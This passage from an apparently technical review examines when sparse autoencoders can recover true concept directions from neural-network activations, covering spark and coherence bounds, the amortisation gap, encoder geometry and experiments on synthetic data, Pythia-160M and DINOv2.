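- concepts are independent, identically distributed and non-negative, and the probability that a given concept is absent approaches 1;
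- no two concept directions have a positive inner product;
- the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, without offsets, and the dictionary has at least d atoms;
- the loss is the reconstruction error alone.

Under these conditions, the true directions, padded with unused atoms if necessary, minimise the loss. The codes are then correct too, because ReLU sets any negative responses from the other atoms to zero.

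The condition on inner products is restrictive because at most 2p non-zero vectors in p dimensions can have pairwise non-positive inner products. A layer with 512 neurons could hold at most 1,024 such concepts, far fewer than the exponentially many that superposition allows in principle.

Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique when the dictionary has exactly d atoms, but this has an exception when the encoder uses ReLU. For example, four concepts in the plane may point in both directions along the two axes, while the four dictionary atoms point in those directions rotated by 45 degrees. ReLU splits each coordinate along the rotated axes into a positive and a negative part, and the decoder recombines them, so every point has zero error even though none of the atoms is a concept. A sparsity term would help, since the activations for each concept sum to 1.41 with the rotated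 atoms and 1 with the true ones.

Away from the sparse limit, an autoencoder can have the correct directions and still produce incorrect codes. Cui and colleagues give an example with three directions at 120 degrees. If the concept strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the input's inner products with those directions are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so the code contains only the first concept, at strength 0.3 instead of 0.7.

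Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow separate encoders and decoders and small positive inner products. They too assume independent concepts and extreme sparsity, and they replace the loss with an approximation that covers only inputs with one active concept. The true dictionary nearly minimises this loss, but the loss is zero whenever the autoencoder reproduces each concept direction separately, which many other dictionaries can do. Tang and colleagues give an example with four known concepts in which the trained autoencoder has nearly zero error but none of its learned directions matches any of the concepts.

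The proposed remedy, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that pulls selected atoms towards directions known in advance. On artificial data, it raised the share of concepts that a TopK autoencoder recovered from 84.9 to 87.6 per cent. On image embeddings from the vision model CLIP, 30 anchors raised the share from zero to 24 per cent. The "true" directions in that test were the average embeddings of image classes, so the result shows better agreement with human categories but does not establish whether CLIP itself uses those averages as concepts.

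### What training reaches

These results about optima leave open whether training finds one. Tang and colleagues describe one way it can fail. With two perpendicular concepts and two atoms, the first atom may respond to both concepts while the second never activates. The first atom can then at best decode to a compromise between the concepts, with a total squared error of 1, although the true dictionary has an error of zero. Small changes to the encoder or the decoder do not reduce the error, and the inactive atom receives no gradient.

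Tang and colleagues prove that the training loss has a partial minimum for every achievable way of grouping the concepts among the atoms with at least two concepts in some group. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss as long as the same atoms respond to the same concepts. Changing both at once might lower it, so training does not necessarily get stuck there. Restarting inactive atoms can also help training escape, and it lowered the final loss when they trained 131,072 atoms on Llama 3.1 8B. They also show that absorption can be a partial minimum, although their argument uses a parent and child concept, which conflicts with their assumption that concepts are independent.

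The result also depends on how the limit changes during training. In the test with 50 concepts, the autoencoder recovered the concepts when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with a limit of 20 and lowered it to the correct value of 11. When they started at 2 and raised the limit to 11, many atoms stayed wrong.

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tested on a larger scale whether training recovers or merges nested concepts. The artificial data had 256 random concept directions in 64 dimensions, with about eight active at once if none were nested. Plascencia paired the concepts and varied the fraction of pairs in which one concept could occur only with the other, the L1 penalty, and the number of atoms. The full design has 165 combinations, of which Plascencia ran ten under the original protocol, with 20 random starts each.

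For a single nested pair, theory predicts that with optimal codes, the best dictionary has one atom for the parent and one for parent and child together, as in the table above. None of the 200 runs produced an atom that met the criterion for such a merger. None recovered the full dictionary either, which required a separate atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 for each of the 256 concepts. Depending on the setting, the median concept's best match had an average cosine between 0.47 and 0.73, compared with about 0.35 expected for the best of 256 random directions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the codes had 10 to 28 times the true density of active entries.

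Doubling the number of updates, which Plascencia tried in one setting, raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 runs covered all 165 combinations with a faster, more common training method. They also produced no full recoveries and no mergers, although a third of them had only 128 atoms and so could not have recovered all 256 concepts.

Ambiguity in the activations probably does not explain the runs without nesting. With probability 1, random directions in 64 dimensions satisfy the spark condition for up to 32 active concepts. More than 32 would almost never be active at once, and any combination of up to 32 was possible. But the training set of 262,144 samples was far smaller than the worst-case theorems require, and Plascencia leaves open whether the encoder, the sample or the optimisation is responsible. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the usual near-linear encoder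 is too simple to reach the solutions that identifiability theory covers.

The study is also limited to one random set of directions and one basic architecture, a ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty and no measures against inactive atoms. Nesting made the child concepts much rarer, so the effect of nesting cannot be separated from the effect of rarity. A single missing concept counts as failed recovery, but a looser criterion would not change the result much. Even in the best setting, only 4.6 per cent of concepts had their own closely matching atom.

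### What the successful tests assume

Other artificial tests show that recovery is possible, sometimes of every concept.

| Test | Concepts | Dimensions | Directions | Atoms | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues, independent concepts | 4 | 50 | perpendicular | 4 | all |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, correct limit | 50 | 100 | perpendicular | 50 | all |
| Tang and colleagues, TopK | 1,000 | 768 | nearly perpendicular | 16,000 | 85% |
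| Plascencia, all 165 combinations | 256 | 64 | random | 128 to 512 | at most 4.6% on average |

Despite the failures described above, the two tests with complete recovery suggest that the objective can lead to the true concepts, even when they are correlated, if the number of atoms and the sparsity are right. But in both tests, the activations are exact linear mixtures, no concept is strictly nested in another, and the directions are perpendicular. Both also have fewer concepts than dimensions, so there is no superposition.

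The 85 per cent figure is informative because Tang and colleagues obtained it with sixteen times as many atoms as concepts, and with about 54 atoms active when only about 10 concepts were. Their data had only 1.3 concepts per dimension, though, and was generated with nearly perpendicular directions. In the same test, ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders had more than 1,500 active atoms per input and recovered nothing, so poorly chosen penalties may explain part of the gap. Plascencia's data had four concepts per dimension and much larger overlaps between directions, which makes the active concepts harder to identify from the encoder's inner products.

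## The encoder as an approximate inverse

The linear mixing model specifies a decoder, G, but no encoder. If G has a spark greater than 2s, each activation z equals Gc for exactly one s-sparse concept vector c. When G is known, extracting the concepts means finding c, so Squires and Ravikumar treat concept extraction as inverting G on sparse vectors. Known algorithms can compute this inverse under further conditions on G, but they are slow because they solve a separate problem for each activation. A sparse autoencoder instead learns one encoder and applies it to every activation, so the accuracy of its codes is limited by how well that encoder approximates the inverse.

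### Solving for one activation at a time

Orthogonal matching pursuit builds a code one atom at a time. It computes the inner product of the activation with every atom and picks the atom whose inner product is largest in absolute value. It then fits the strengths of all the atoms picked so far by least squares, subtracts the fit from the activation, and repeats the search on the remainder.

Plain matching pursuit distorts the strengths when atoms overlap, because it skips the refit. Suppose z = 2g₁ + g₂, where the two unit atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The first atom's inner product with z is 2.5, because it includes half of the second concept's strength. Subtracting 2.5g₁ leaves only 0.75 for the second atom. The refit recovers the correct strengths, 2 and 1.

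Iterative thresholding adjusts all strengths together. It starts from a = 0 and repeats the update

a ← shrink(a + ηDᵀ(z − Da))

where η is a step size and "shrink" moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. With a suitable step size, the updates converge to a minimum of the L1 loss for that activation, with the dictionary held fixed. FISTA is a faster version that adds momentum. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, put the usual number of updates at 100 to 300.

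On the first update Da is zero, so the result is shrink(ηDᵀz), a linear map followed by a threshold. A ReLU encoder with W = ηDᵀ and a negative offset computes the same thing, except that it sets negative entries to zero. Later updates remove interference by subtracting the current reconstruction Da from z. A standard sparse autoencoder stops after one step, although its trained W need not be a multiple of Dᵀ. Statisticians call this approach amortised inference, because the computation used to train the encoder is spread over all later inputs.

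### When one step is enough

Take an encoder that knows the true directions, scaled to unit length, and uses them as its rows. Its score for concept i is

gᵢ · z = cᵢ + Σⱼ cⱼ (gᵢ · gⱼ), summing over the other active concepts j

Let μ be the mutual coherence, and let c_min and c_max be the smallest and largest absolute strengths among the s active concepts. An active concept's score is at least c_min − (s − 1)μc_max in absolute value, because at most s − 1 others interfere with it. An inactive concept's score is at most sμc_max. Keeping the s largest scores therefore gives the right support whenever

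c_min / c_max > (2s − 1)μ

This is the classical condition for a single thresholding step. Joel Tropp showed in 2004 that orthogonal matching pursuit needs only (2s − 1)μ < 1, however unequal the strengths are.

An example with 32 concepts in 16 dimensions shows the difference. The first 16 atoms are the coordinate directions. The other 16 are perpendicular to one another, and all their entries are 1/4 or −1/4, with the first entry always positive. Two atoms from different groups have a cosine similarity of ±1/4, so μ = 1/4. Any four atoms are linearly independent, so 2-sparse codes are unique. For s = 2, thresholding is guaranteed to work if the weaker concept is more than three quarters as strong as the other.

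If concepts 1 and 2 are active with strengths 5 and 4, a ratio of 0.8, their scores are 5 and 4. No other score exceeds (5 + 4)/4 = 2.25, so TopK with k = 2 picks the right pair. If the strengths are 8 and 1 instead, the active concepts score 8 and 1, while every atom in the second group scores (8 + 1)/4 = 2.25 or (8 − 1)/4 = 1.75. Concept 2 then ranks eighteenth, and TopK picks concept 1 and an absent concept. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks concept 1 first and subtracts 8g₁, which leaves exactly g₂, so it picks concept 2 next.

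The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For this pair of concepts, thresholding works down to a ratio of 1/3. In larger dictionaries the condition is very pessimistic, because it assumes that all interference adds up, whereas with random directions much of it cancels. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine similarity is about 0.19, so the condition covers at most three active concepts, even if they are equally strong.

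For a rough estimate, suppose 40 concepts are active, each with strength 1, and the interference on each score is random noise with a standard deviation of √(40/768), or 0.23. Few inactive atoms get a high score by chance, but there are over 4,000 of them, so TopK with k = 40 would pick about four wrong atoms per input. Unequal strengths would raise that number, because inactive atoms can more easily outscore weak concepts.

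### The amortisation gap

O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that no W can remove this interference completely. They call the remaining difference between the encoder's best codes and the optimal ones the amortisation gap. The theorem applies to encoders made of one linear map followed by ReLU. It assumes more concepts than dimensions, at least two concepts that can be active together, and a mixing matrix with the restricted isometry property, so that a better algorithm could recover the codes.

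The proof is short. For non-negative strengths, and in the notation used here, it runs as follows.

1. The encoder's scores are WGc. The d-by-d matrix WG has rank at most p, because it passes through p dimensions.
2. When concept i is active alone, its score must equal its strength.
3. When concepts i and j are active together, the score for i must still equal the strength of i. Scores add, so concept j must contribute nothing to it.
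4. If this holds for every pair, WG has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, where it has none. Its rank is then d, which is larger than p, a contradiction.

The argument needs every concept to occur alone and every pair to occur together, which the theorem assumes without stating. The example of three directions at 120 degrees shows why pairs must occur together. If only one concept is active at a time, ReLU removes all the interference and the codes are exact, even though the directions are not orthogonal. If strengths vary freely, the same argument also covers offsets, JumpReLU and TopK, since they all pass the selected scores through unchanged.

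The theorem does not quantify the gap. It also does not show that the encoder picks the wrong concepts, because an encoder could find every support and get only the strengths wrong. Those errors would matter little to someone who wants to know which concepts are present.

O'Neill and Klindt compared ways of recovering sparse codes in simulations with 16 concepts, 8 dimensions and 3 active concepts. They measured recovery by mean correlation, matching learned code entries to true concepts and averaging the absolute correlations, so 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder. When they fixed the true dictionary instead, optimising each code separately gave the best result. The tests used plain autoencoders with an L1 penalty, not TopK.

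On GPT-2, adding a hidden layer to the encoder modestly lowered the normalised error, from 0.062 to 0.051 with about 40 atoms active per token. Automatically generated descriptions predicted the activity of 200 sampled atoms about equally well for both encoders. This is evidence against the worry that stronger encoders produce less interpretable atoms, but it can't show which encoder's codes were closer to the true ones.

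### The geometry that an encoder assumes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe encoders in terms of projections. The encoder computes Wz + e and then replaces the result with the nearest point in a permitted set. For ReLU, the set contains all vectors without negative entries. TopK further restricts the set to vectors with at most k non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines ReLU with a step function.

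The choice of encoder determines the region of activation space in which an atom can be active. For an atom to be active for only one concept, that region must match the region the concept occupies.

| Encoder | Region where an atom is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Concepts that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| TopK | A union of pyramid-shaped regions | Concepts that differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |

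Neither description fits every concept researchers have found in language models. Some concepts differ in magnitude instead of direction. The days of the week lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts seem to need only one. TopK uses the same number of atoms for every input, so it adapts poorly to concepts with different numbers of dimensions. ReLU can vary the number of atoms, but its flat boundaries cannot enclose a concept that surrounds or lies between others. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that different autoencoders can find different concepts in the same activations, and they designed one, SpaDE, to handle both problems.

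Adding the encoder's assumptions to the mixing model restricts the class to models whose concepts the encoder recovers exactly. Squires and Ravikumar explain why their theorem does not apply to this class, and so cannot be used to prove uniqueness for it. The theorem requires a set of permitted concept distributions and a separate set of permitted mixing matrices, with every combination allowed. If the encoder must be exact, whether a matrix is permitted depends on the concept distribution. For instance, the matrix with three directions at 120 degrees is permitted if concepts occur one at a time but not if they occur in pairs.

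Squires and Ravikumar recommend treating the encoder as an approximation to the true inverse rather than as an extra assumption about the concepts. The rank argument is a further reason to do so. If s is at least 2 and there are more concepts than dimensions, none of these encoders can exactly recover the concepts of any model that satisfies the uniqueness theorem's conditions.

### New combinations of known concepts

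The encoder's approximation errors are most apparent when concepts appear in combinations that were missing from training. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 50 to 10,000 concepts with random directions. Usually ten concepts were active, with strengths between 0 and 1. Concept 1 occurred only with concepts from the first half of the list during training, and only with concepts from the second half during testing. A classifier then predicted from the codes whether concept 1 had a strength above 0.5.

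FISTA with the true dictionary solved the task at every size, with an accuracy of about 0.97 and a mean correlation of at least 0.83 (the more conservative of two reported figures). The activations therefore contained enough information to solve the task. Codes from sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the raw activations. A third method learned its own dictionary by alternating between FISTA codes and dictionary updates. With up to 500 concepts, it reached an accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear classifier on the raw activations.

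Replacing the encoder with FISTA while keeping each trained dictionary tests whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault. For most autoencoders, this barely helped. The mean correlation stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while alternating learning reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the sizes where it worked. Tuning the sparsity penalty helped modestly at best. A solver can only optimize the sparse code over the atoms already in the dictionary, so if none of them points along concept 1, no entry of the code will follow that concept closely.

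| | 100 concepts | 5,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of atoms with true directions, TopK | 0.93 | 0.2 to 0.35 |
| The same, alternating learning with FISTA | above 0.9 | about 0.25 |
| Share of active atoms that are correct, TopK | 49% | 3% |
| Share of active atoms that are correct, ReLU | about 10% | 0.9% |

TopK with 100 concepts is an exception to the main finding because its dictionary was good and its encoder was the weaker part. FISTA on its dictionary reached a mean correlation of about 0.87 on the new combinations. In the experiments that varied the amount of data, TopK's own codes stayed at around 0.35 to 0.45, even on familiar combinations.

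With 5,000 concepts, both kinds of dictionary learning may have failed for lack of data. The experiments that varied the number of concepts used 5,000 training samples with ten concepts active at a time, so each of the 5,000 concepts occurred about ten times. With 100 concepts, alternating learning improved from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the sample grew from 100 to 1,000, while none of the autoencoders matched it even with 100,000 samples. Nobody has reported the same comparison for 5,000 concepts.

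A larger encoder does not necessarily generalize better to new combinations of concepts. In a small example with three concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained on two of the three possible pairs. Adding a hidden layer made the codes almost perfect on those pairs, but the encoder then encoded every input from the third pair as if it came from one of the training pairs. Solving for each input's code separately avoids this particular error because it uses only the dictionary and the activation.

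The advantage was small on real language models. Classifiers trained on codes from alternating learning averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy over eight text-classification tasks with activations from Gemma 2 2B, compared with 94.6 for TopK codes and 95.6 for raw activations. These tasks did not withhold any combinations, and a classifier can combine many atoms, so the scores are weak evidence of whether single atoms match concepts.

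### How an encoder can spoil a dictionary

Replacing the encoder after training cannot undo its effect on the decoder, which learned from the encoder's codes. When the encoder activates the wrong atom during training, the next update changes that atom to fit an input that doesn't contain its concept. Proofs that gradient-based methods find the true dictionary depend on avoiding this. *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018) identifies "support consistency" as the common ingredient of such proofs for sparse codes. Support consistency means that the estimated codes are non-zero in the same positions as the true ones.

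Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, describe another route by which the encoder affects the atoms. Write the activation as z = Da + r, where r is the reconstruction error, and leave out the decoder's offset. An active atom's code is then

aᵢ = wᵢ · z + eᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼ (wᵢ · dⱼ) + eᵢ + wᵢ · r

where wᵢ is the encoder's row for atom i and dⱼ is atom j. Suppose the encoder's rows are equal to the unit-length atoms, there are no offsets, and the codes are the best possible for the chosen support. Then r is perpendicular to every active atom and the last term vanishes. What remains says that the interference from the other active atoms must add up to zero. If the strengths on that support vary enough, this is possible only if atoms that are active together are perpendicular.

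If the true directions overlap, an autoencoder with these restrictions cannot get both the codes and the atoms right. Offsets, longer encoder rows and encoder directions that differ from the atoms all ease this trade-off. On activations from Pythia-160M, Costa and Tolooshams found that the restricted designs reduced overlap specifically among atoms that were active together, as the calculation predicts.

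In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) attribute the trade-offs among absorption, feature splitting and inactive atoms to the shared encoder. Optimising codes partly or wholly for each input made these problems milder. But the encoder cannot be the only cause, because Dorrell's analysis optimises every code directly and its best dictionary still cannot keep separate atoms for a parent concept and its child.

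One way to keep the encoder's errors from changing the dictionary is to learn the mixing model first and the encoder afterwards. Squires and Ravikumar describe a version in which one draws concept vectors from the learned model, computes the activations they produce, and trains an encoder to recover the vectors from those activations. The encoder may still be inaccurate.

### The right dictionary with the wrong codes

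A correct dictionary and perfect reconstruction do not guarantee correct codes. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Fumero (2026) presented at a workshop, makes this point and derives bounds on the remaining error. In the earlier example with six directions in four dimensions, g₅ = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄. Even with the correct dictionary, an encoder that activates concepts 1 to 4 when only concept 5 is active reconstructs the activation exactly. The uniqueness theorem rules out this code only because its four non-zero entries exceed the limit of s = 2, which a ReLU encoder does not enforce.

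Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some dictionaries, different encoders can produce the same reconstructions even when the number of active atoms is limited.

The upper bound on the error in the codes depends on the coherence of the dictionary and the number of active concepts, which also determine interference in the thresholding condition. The lower bound comes from instability when codes pass repeatedly through the decoder and encoder, since an encoder that inverted the decoder would return the code it started from. In the example with 32 concepts, the true code has strengths 8 and 1 on concepts 1 and 2. Decoding it gives the original activation, and encoding that with TopK returns 8 on concept 1 and 2.25 on a concept that was absent. Decoding and encoding again changes these strengths to about 8.6 and 4.3.

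The proposed remedy is a training penalty that encourages such self-consistency. It needs no change to the architecture and improved the recovery of codes on artificial and real data. But a self-consistent code can still be wrong. In Cui and colleagues' example with three directions at 120 degrees, the encoder finds only one of the three active concepts and underestimates its strength, yet decoding that code and encoding the result gives exactly the same code.

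## Checking for the missing conditions and enforcing them

Ordinary training does not enforce the spark condition, but one can test for it afterwards. Squires and Ravikumar propose checking whether the decoder of a trained sparse autoencoder has spark greater than 2s. If it does, the learned mixing matrix meets the requirement in their uniqueness theorem.

### What a pass would establish

Squires and Ravikumar conclude only that the learned model is identifiable within the spark-constrained class. Every model in that class that produces the same activation distribution as the learned model has the same concepts, up to order and scale. The class also requires support richness, so one would have to check the learned codes as well as the decoder.

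The spark condition concerns whether a dictionary can be identified from the learned model's reconstructions, which differ from the network's activations whenever reconstruction is inexact. For example, points spread evenly over a disc can be modelled with 180 atoms spaced one degree apart over half a circle, with one atom active at a time and a strength of either sign. No two atoms are parallel, so the spark is 3 and the dictionary passes for s = 1. But rotating every atom by half a degree gives a second dictionary that also passes and fits the disc equally well. Each dictionary's reconstructions fall on 180 lines that determine its atoms, even though the disc has no concepts to find.

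A pass would mean more if the learned model also fit the data exactly. If its codes also had support richness, then by the counting argument it would match every other model that fits exactly with the same number of concepts and the same sparsity limit. But no test of the decoder can show that the true model is one of these.

### Exact dependence and near-dependence

Computing the spark of a matrix is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every matrix. The direct method checks every set of 2s columns. With 4,096 atoms and s = 40, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 columns.

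We would learn little from computing a dictionary's spark, even if we could. A dictionary in p dimensions with random continuous entries has spark p + 1 with probability 1, and so does any dictionary after a tiny random change to its entries. Unless training creates exact linear relations among 768 or fewer atoms, a dictionary in 768 dimensions has spark 769, far above the 81 needed for s = 40.

The earlier example of a concept that duplicates two others shows why passing such a test tells us little. In that example, g₃ was (g₁ + g₂)/√2, so g₁ + g₂ had two codes. Tilting g₃ out of the plane by a thousandth of a radian makes the three directions independent. The two codes then give different activations, but they differ by only 0.1 per cent of the activation's length, which any realistic reconstruction error hides. With noise, it is more useful to measure how close a set of atoms is to being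 dependent.

### What coherence can certify

Squires and Ravikumar note that one can compute lower bounds on the spark from mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity μ between two atoms. The standard bound is

spark ≥ 1 + 1/μ

It takes a few lines to prove. Suppose n unit-length atoms are dependent, so that some combination of them with weights a₁ to aₙ equals zero. Let aᵢ be the largest weight in absolute value. Taking the inner product of the combination with atom i gives

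aᵢ = −Σⱼ aⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ), summing over the other n − 1 atoms

The right-hand side is at most (n − 1)μ|aᵢ| in absolute value, so (n − 1)μ ≥ 1 and therefore n ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

To certify a sparsity level s, this bound needs μ < 1/(2s − 1). For s = 40, the coherence must be below 1/79, or about 0.0127. But a large dictionary cannot have such a low coherence. The Welch bound states that m unit vectors in p dimensions satisfy

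μ² ≥ (m − p) / (p(m − 1))

The bound holds because the m-by-m matrix of their inner products has at most p non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to m. The squares of the eigenvalues therefore add up to at least m²/p. This sum also equals the sum of the squared inner products, which is at most m + m(m − 1)μ². So m²/p ≤ m + m(m − 1)μ², and rearranging gives the bound.

For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.0325. Even a dictionary that reached this minimum would have a certified spark of only 32, enough for s = 15. In 768 dimensions, no dictionary with more than 875 atoms has low enough coherence to certify s = 40.

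Real dictionaries do worse than the ideal. For 4,096 random directions, the bound certifies only s = 3, the same limit as for thresholding with equally strong concepts. Trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, and one such pair reduces the certified value to s = 1. The spark can still be high when the bound fails to certify it, since those random directions have spark 769 with probability 1.

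### Restricted isometry

The restricted isometry property measures near-dependence directly. A dictionary D has this property at level δ, for codes with at most 2s active atoms, if every such code a satisfies

(1 − δ)‖a‖² ≤ ‖Da‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖a‖²

When δ is below 1, no non-zero code with at most 2s non-zero entries decodes to zero, so the spark is greater than 2s. This condition also limits the effect of noise. If two s-sparse codes both reconstruct an activation to within ε, they are at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) apart, which is 2.8ε for δ = 0.5 and 20ε for δ = 0.99.

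For one set of atoms, δ is the smallest number for which all eigenvalues of their inner-product matrix lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, and it is easy to compute. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, random matrix theory predicts eigenvalues between roughly 0.46 and 1.75, so δ is about 0.75. But the definition requires the largest δ over all 10¹⁷⁰ sets, and finding it is again NP-hard. Coherence gives the bound δ ≤ (2s − 1)μ, which fails to guarantee δ < 1 exactly where the spark bound fails.

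Nelson and colleagues make the condition measurable by applying it only where data occur. They combine the supports of two inputs' codes and require the inequality to hold for every code supported on the combined set. They trained on 512 million activations from a language model, which give about 10¹⁷ pairs of inputs, and one can estimate the condition from a sample of these pairs.

The weaker condition still excludes some trained dictionaries. Suppose a dictionary contains an atom and its near opposite, and that one input activates the first while another activates the second. The combined support of the two inputs then contains both atoms, whose sum is almost zero, so δ is close to 1.

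In practice, Nelson and colleagues use their eigenvalue score, the average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1, but a low score does not guarantee that δ is below 1. Even their best-conditioned dictionary for a language model scored 0.114, which allows up to 8 zero eigenvalues out of 80.

### A theorem about two trained autoencoders

With this condition, Nelson and colleagues prove that two separately trained autoencoders must nearly agree. Both autoencoders have the same number of atoms and use k of them for each input, and both must meet these premises:

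- The data-restricted isometry property holds with δ below 1.
- For every atom, there are two observed supports that have only that atom in common, and no two atoms always occur together.
- On each observed support, the strengths spread over a region of positive volume, with a density above some positive level.
- Activations have bounded length, and the reconstruction error on every input is below a limit that depends on k, δ and how varied the strengths are.
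- Each code has the best possible strengths for its support.

Then, after reordering and sign changes, the differences between corresponding atoms and codes shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. The proof resembles the one for exact mixtures but uses nearly equal subspaces instead of equal ones.

They repaired the premise about the strengths while translating the proof into Lean with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. The repaired premise guarantees a varied batch of k inputs that share a support in both autoencoders. The translation also showed that the bounds hold even if the strengths are not the best possible and some atoms always occur together. Lean has checked the argument from the existence of varied batches onwards, but the step from the repaired premise to those batches still has only an ordinary written proof.

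The repair makes the error limit stricter. The limit is proportional to ζ, a measure of how varied the batch is, and the repaired proof gives only a worst-case value for ζ. For k = 40 and activations of length 1, that value is less than 6 × 10⁻³², which puts the permitted error below 10⁻³³ of an activation's length, far too small for the computers that train autoencoders to resolve. Real data may well have a much larger ζ, but Nelson and colleagues report no estimate of it, and the earlier comparison with measured errors used a generous value of about 1.

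The theorem assumes nothing about how the activations arose. They may lie on a curved surface that the autoencoders approximate with flat patches, in which case the theorem implies that two good approximations use nearly the same patches. Nelson and colleagues say they cannot claim to recover a particular ground truth, or that agreement will persist on data from a different distribution.

Feature absorption shows how the theorem could apply to a wrong dictionary. Absorption produces one atom for the parent alone and another for parent and child together. These atoms are never active on the same input and are 45 degrees apart, so they can satisfy the premises if the other atoms do. The theorem would then guarantee agreement on the absorbed dictionary. The true pair of directions cannot satisfy the premises, because every support that contains the child's atom also contains the parent's.

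### Three changes to the autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues also modified the standard TopK autoencoder to bring it closer to the theory. First, they kept the k entries with the largest absolute values, so that codes could be negative. Next, they added a penalty on the eigenvalue score, which gave what they call an identifiable sparse autoencoder. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that repeats

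a ← AbsTopK(Sa + W(z − b))

five times, starting from a = 0. AbsTopK is the signed selection rule, and training learns the matrix S. The repetition lets the encoder correct for interference, much as iterative thresholding does.

They trained each version several times with different random seeds and matched the atoms of each pair of runs. The table shows the average absolute cosine similarity of matched atoms and the average overlap of supports, which is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Each dictionary had 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, with k = 40.

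| Data | Autoencoder | Atom similarity | Support overlap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random directions | TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.447 |
| | Signed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.318 |
| | Signed, with penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.318 |
| | Signed, with penalty and five steps | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.001 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| | Signed | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
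| | Signed, with penalty | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| | Signed, with penalty and five steps | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.217 |
| | Signed | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.235 |
| | Signed, with penalty | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.237 |
| | Signed, with penalty and five steps | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.191 |

On the synthetic data, the final version comes close to a complete solution. But the comparison with standard TopK is not quite fair, because the synthetic strengths come from a Gaussian distribution and can have either sign, while TopK codes are in practice never negative. A TopK autoencoder therefore needs two opposite atoms for each of the 4,096 directions, but it has only half as many atoms as that requires. Allowing negative codes accounts for most of the improvement in atom similarity, from 0.606 to 0.935.

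The encoder accounts for most of the improvement in the codes. To separate its effect from the dictionary's, Nelson and colleagues also computed codes with orthogonal matching pursuit on the finished dictionaries. For the signed version without the penalty, pursuit raised the support overlap from 0.487 to 0.914. The dictionaries could therefore yield consistent codes, but the one-step encoder did not produce them.

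The results were different on real activations, where the five-step encoder reconstructed best on both Pythia-160M and DINOv2 but its runs agreed least. On Pythia, its overlap of 0.375 means two runs share about 22 of the 40 atoms active on a typical input, compared with about 31 for the signed version with the simple encoder. Pursuit lowered the overlap for every version on both networks.

Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to optimisation, and add that the dictionaries may be too small for the data. Alternatively, the activations may not be sparse linear mixtures, in which case a more flexible encoder could find many different approximations of similar quality. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, but they show that lower error does not necessarily make runs more similar.

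The penalty had mixed effects. On Pythia, it improved the eigenvalue score from 0.183 to 0.114 and raised the overlap under pursuit from 0.398 to 0.472, although the atoms agreed slightly less. Better conditioning therefore seems to make codes more consistent when a solver computes them. With the trained encoder, however, the penalty lowered the overlap on Pythia and raised it on DINOv2.

Greater agreement did not clearly improve usefulness either. In a test that deletes atoms to remove a spurious correlation from a classifier, standard TopK scored 0.381 and the three modified versions scored between 0.293 and 0.348. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the test may favour TopK, because a strength of zero more clearly means "absent" when no strength is negative.

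### Forcing the atoms apart

The eigenvalue penalty is one of several methods that push atoms towards being perpendicular. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why this should help. In an L1 problem with a fixed dictionary, the best code becomes more sensitive to small changes in the activation as the active atoms become closer to linearly dependent and as they overlap more with inactive ones. A single-step encoder has difficulty learning such an unstable map.

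These methods make the learned dictionary well conditioned, but they still assume that the true concept directions are well separated. If two concepts have directions 60 degrees apart, a decoder whose atoms must be perpendicular can't contain both directions. Principal component analysis has the same limitation.

A second synthetic test by Nelson and colleagues suggests that this can happen with a mild penalty too. They drew the true directions from clusters, so many were close together. The penalty reduced the eigenvalue score from 0.229 to 0.095. The five-step version, with the same penalty, scored 0.230, had by far the lowest error, and agreed best between runs. If the five-step version's dictionary was close to the true one, the atoms that scored 0.095 were further apart than the true directions.

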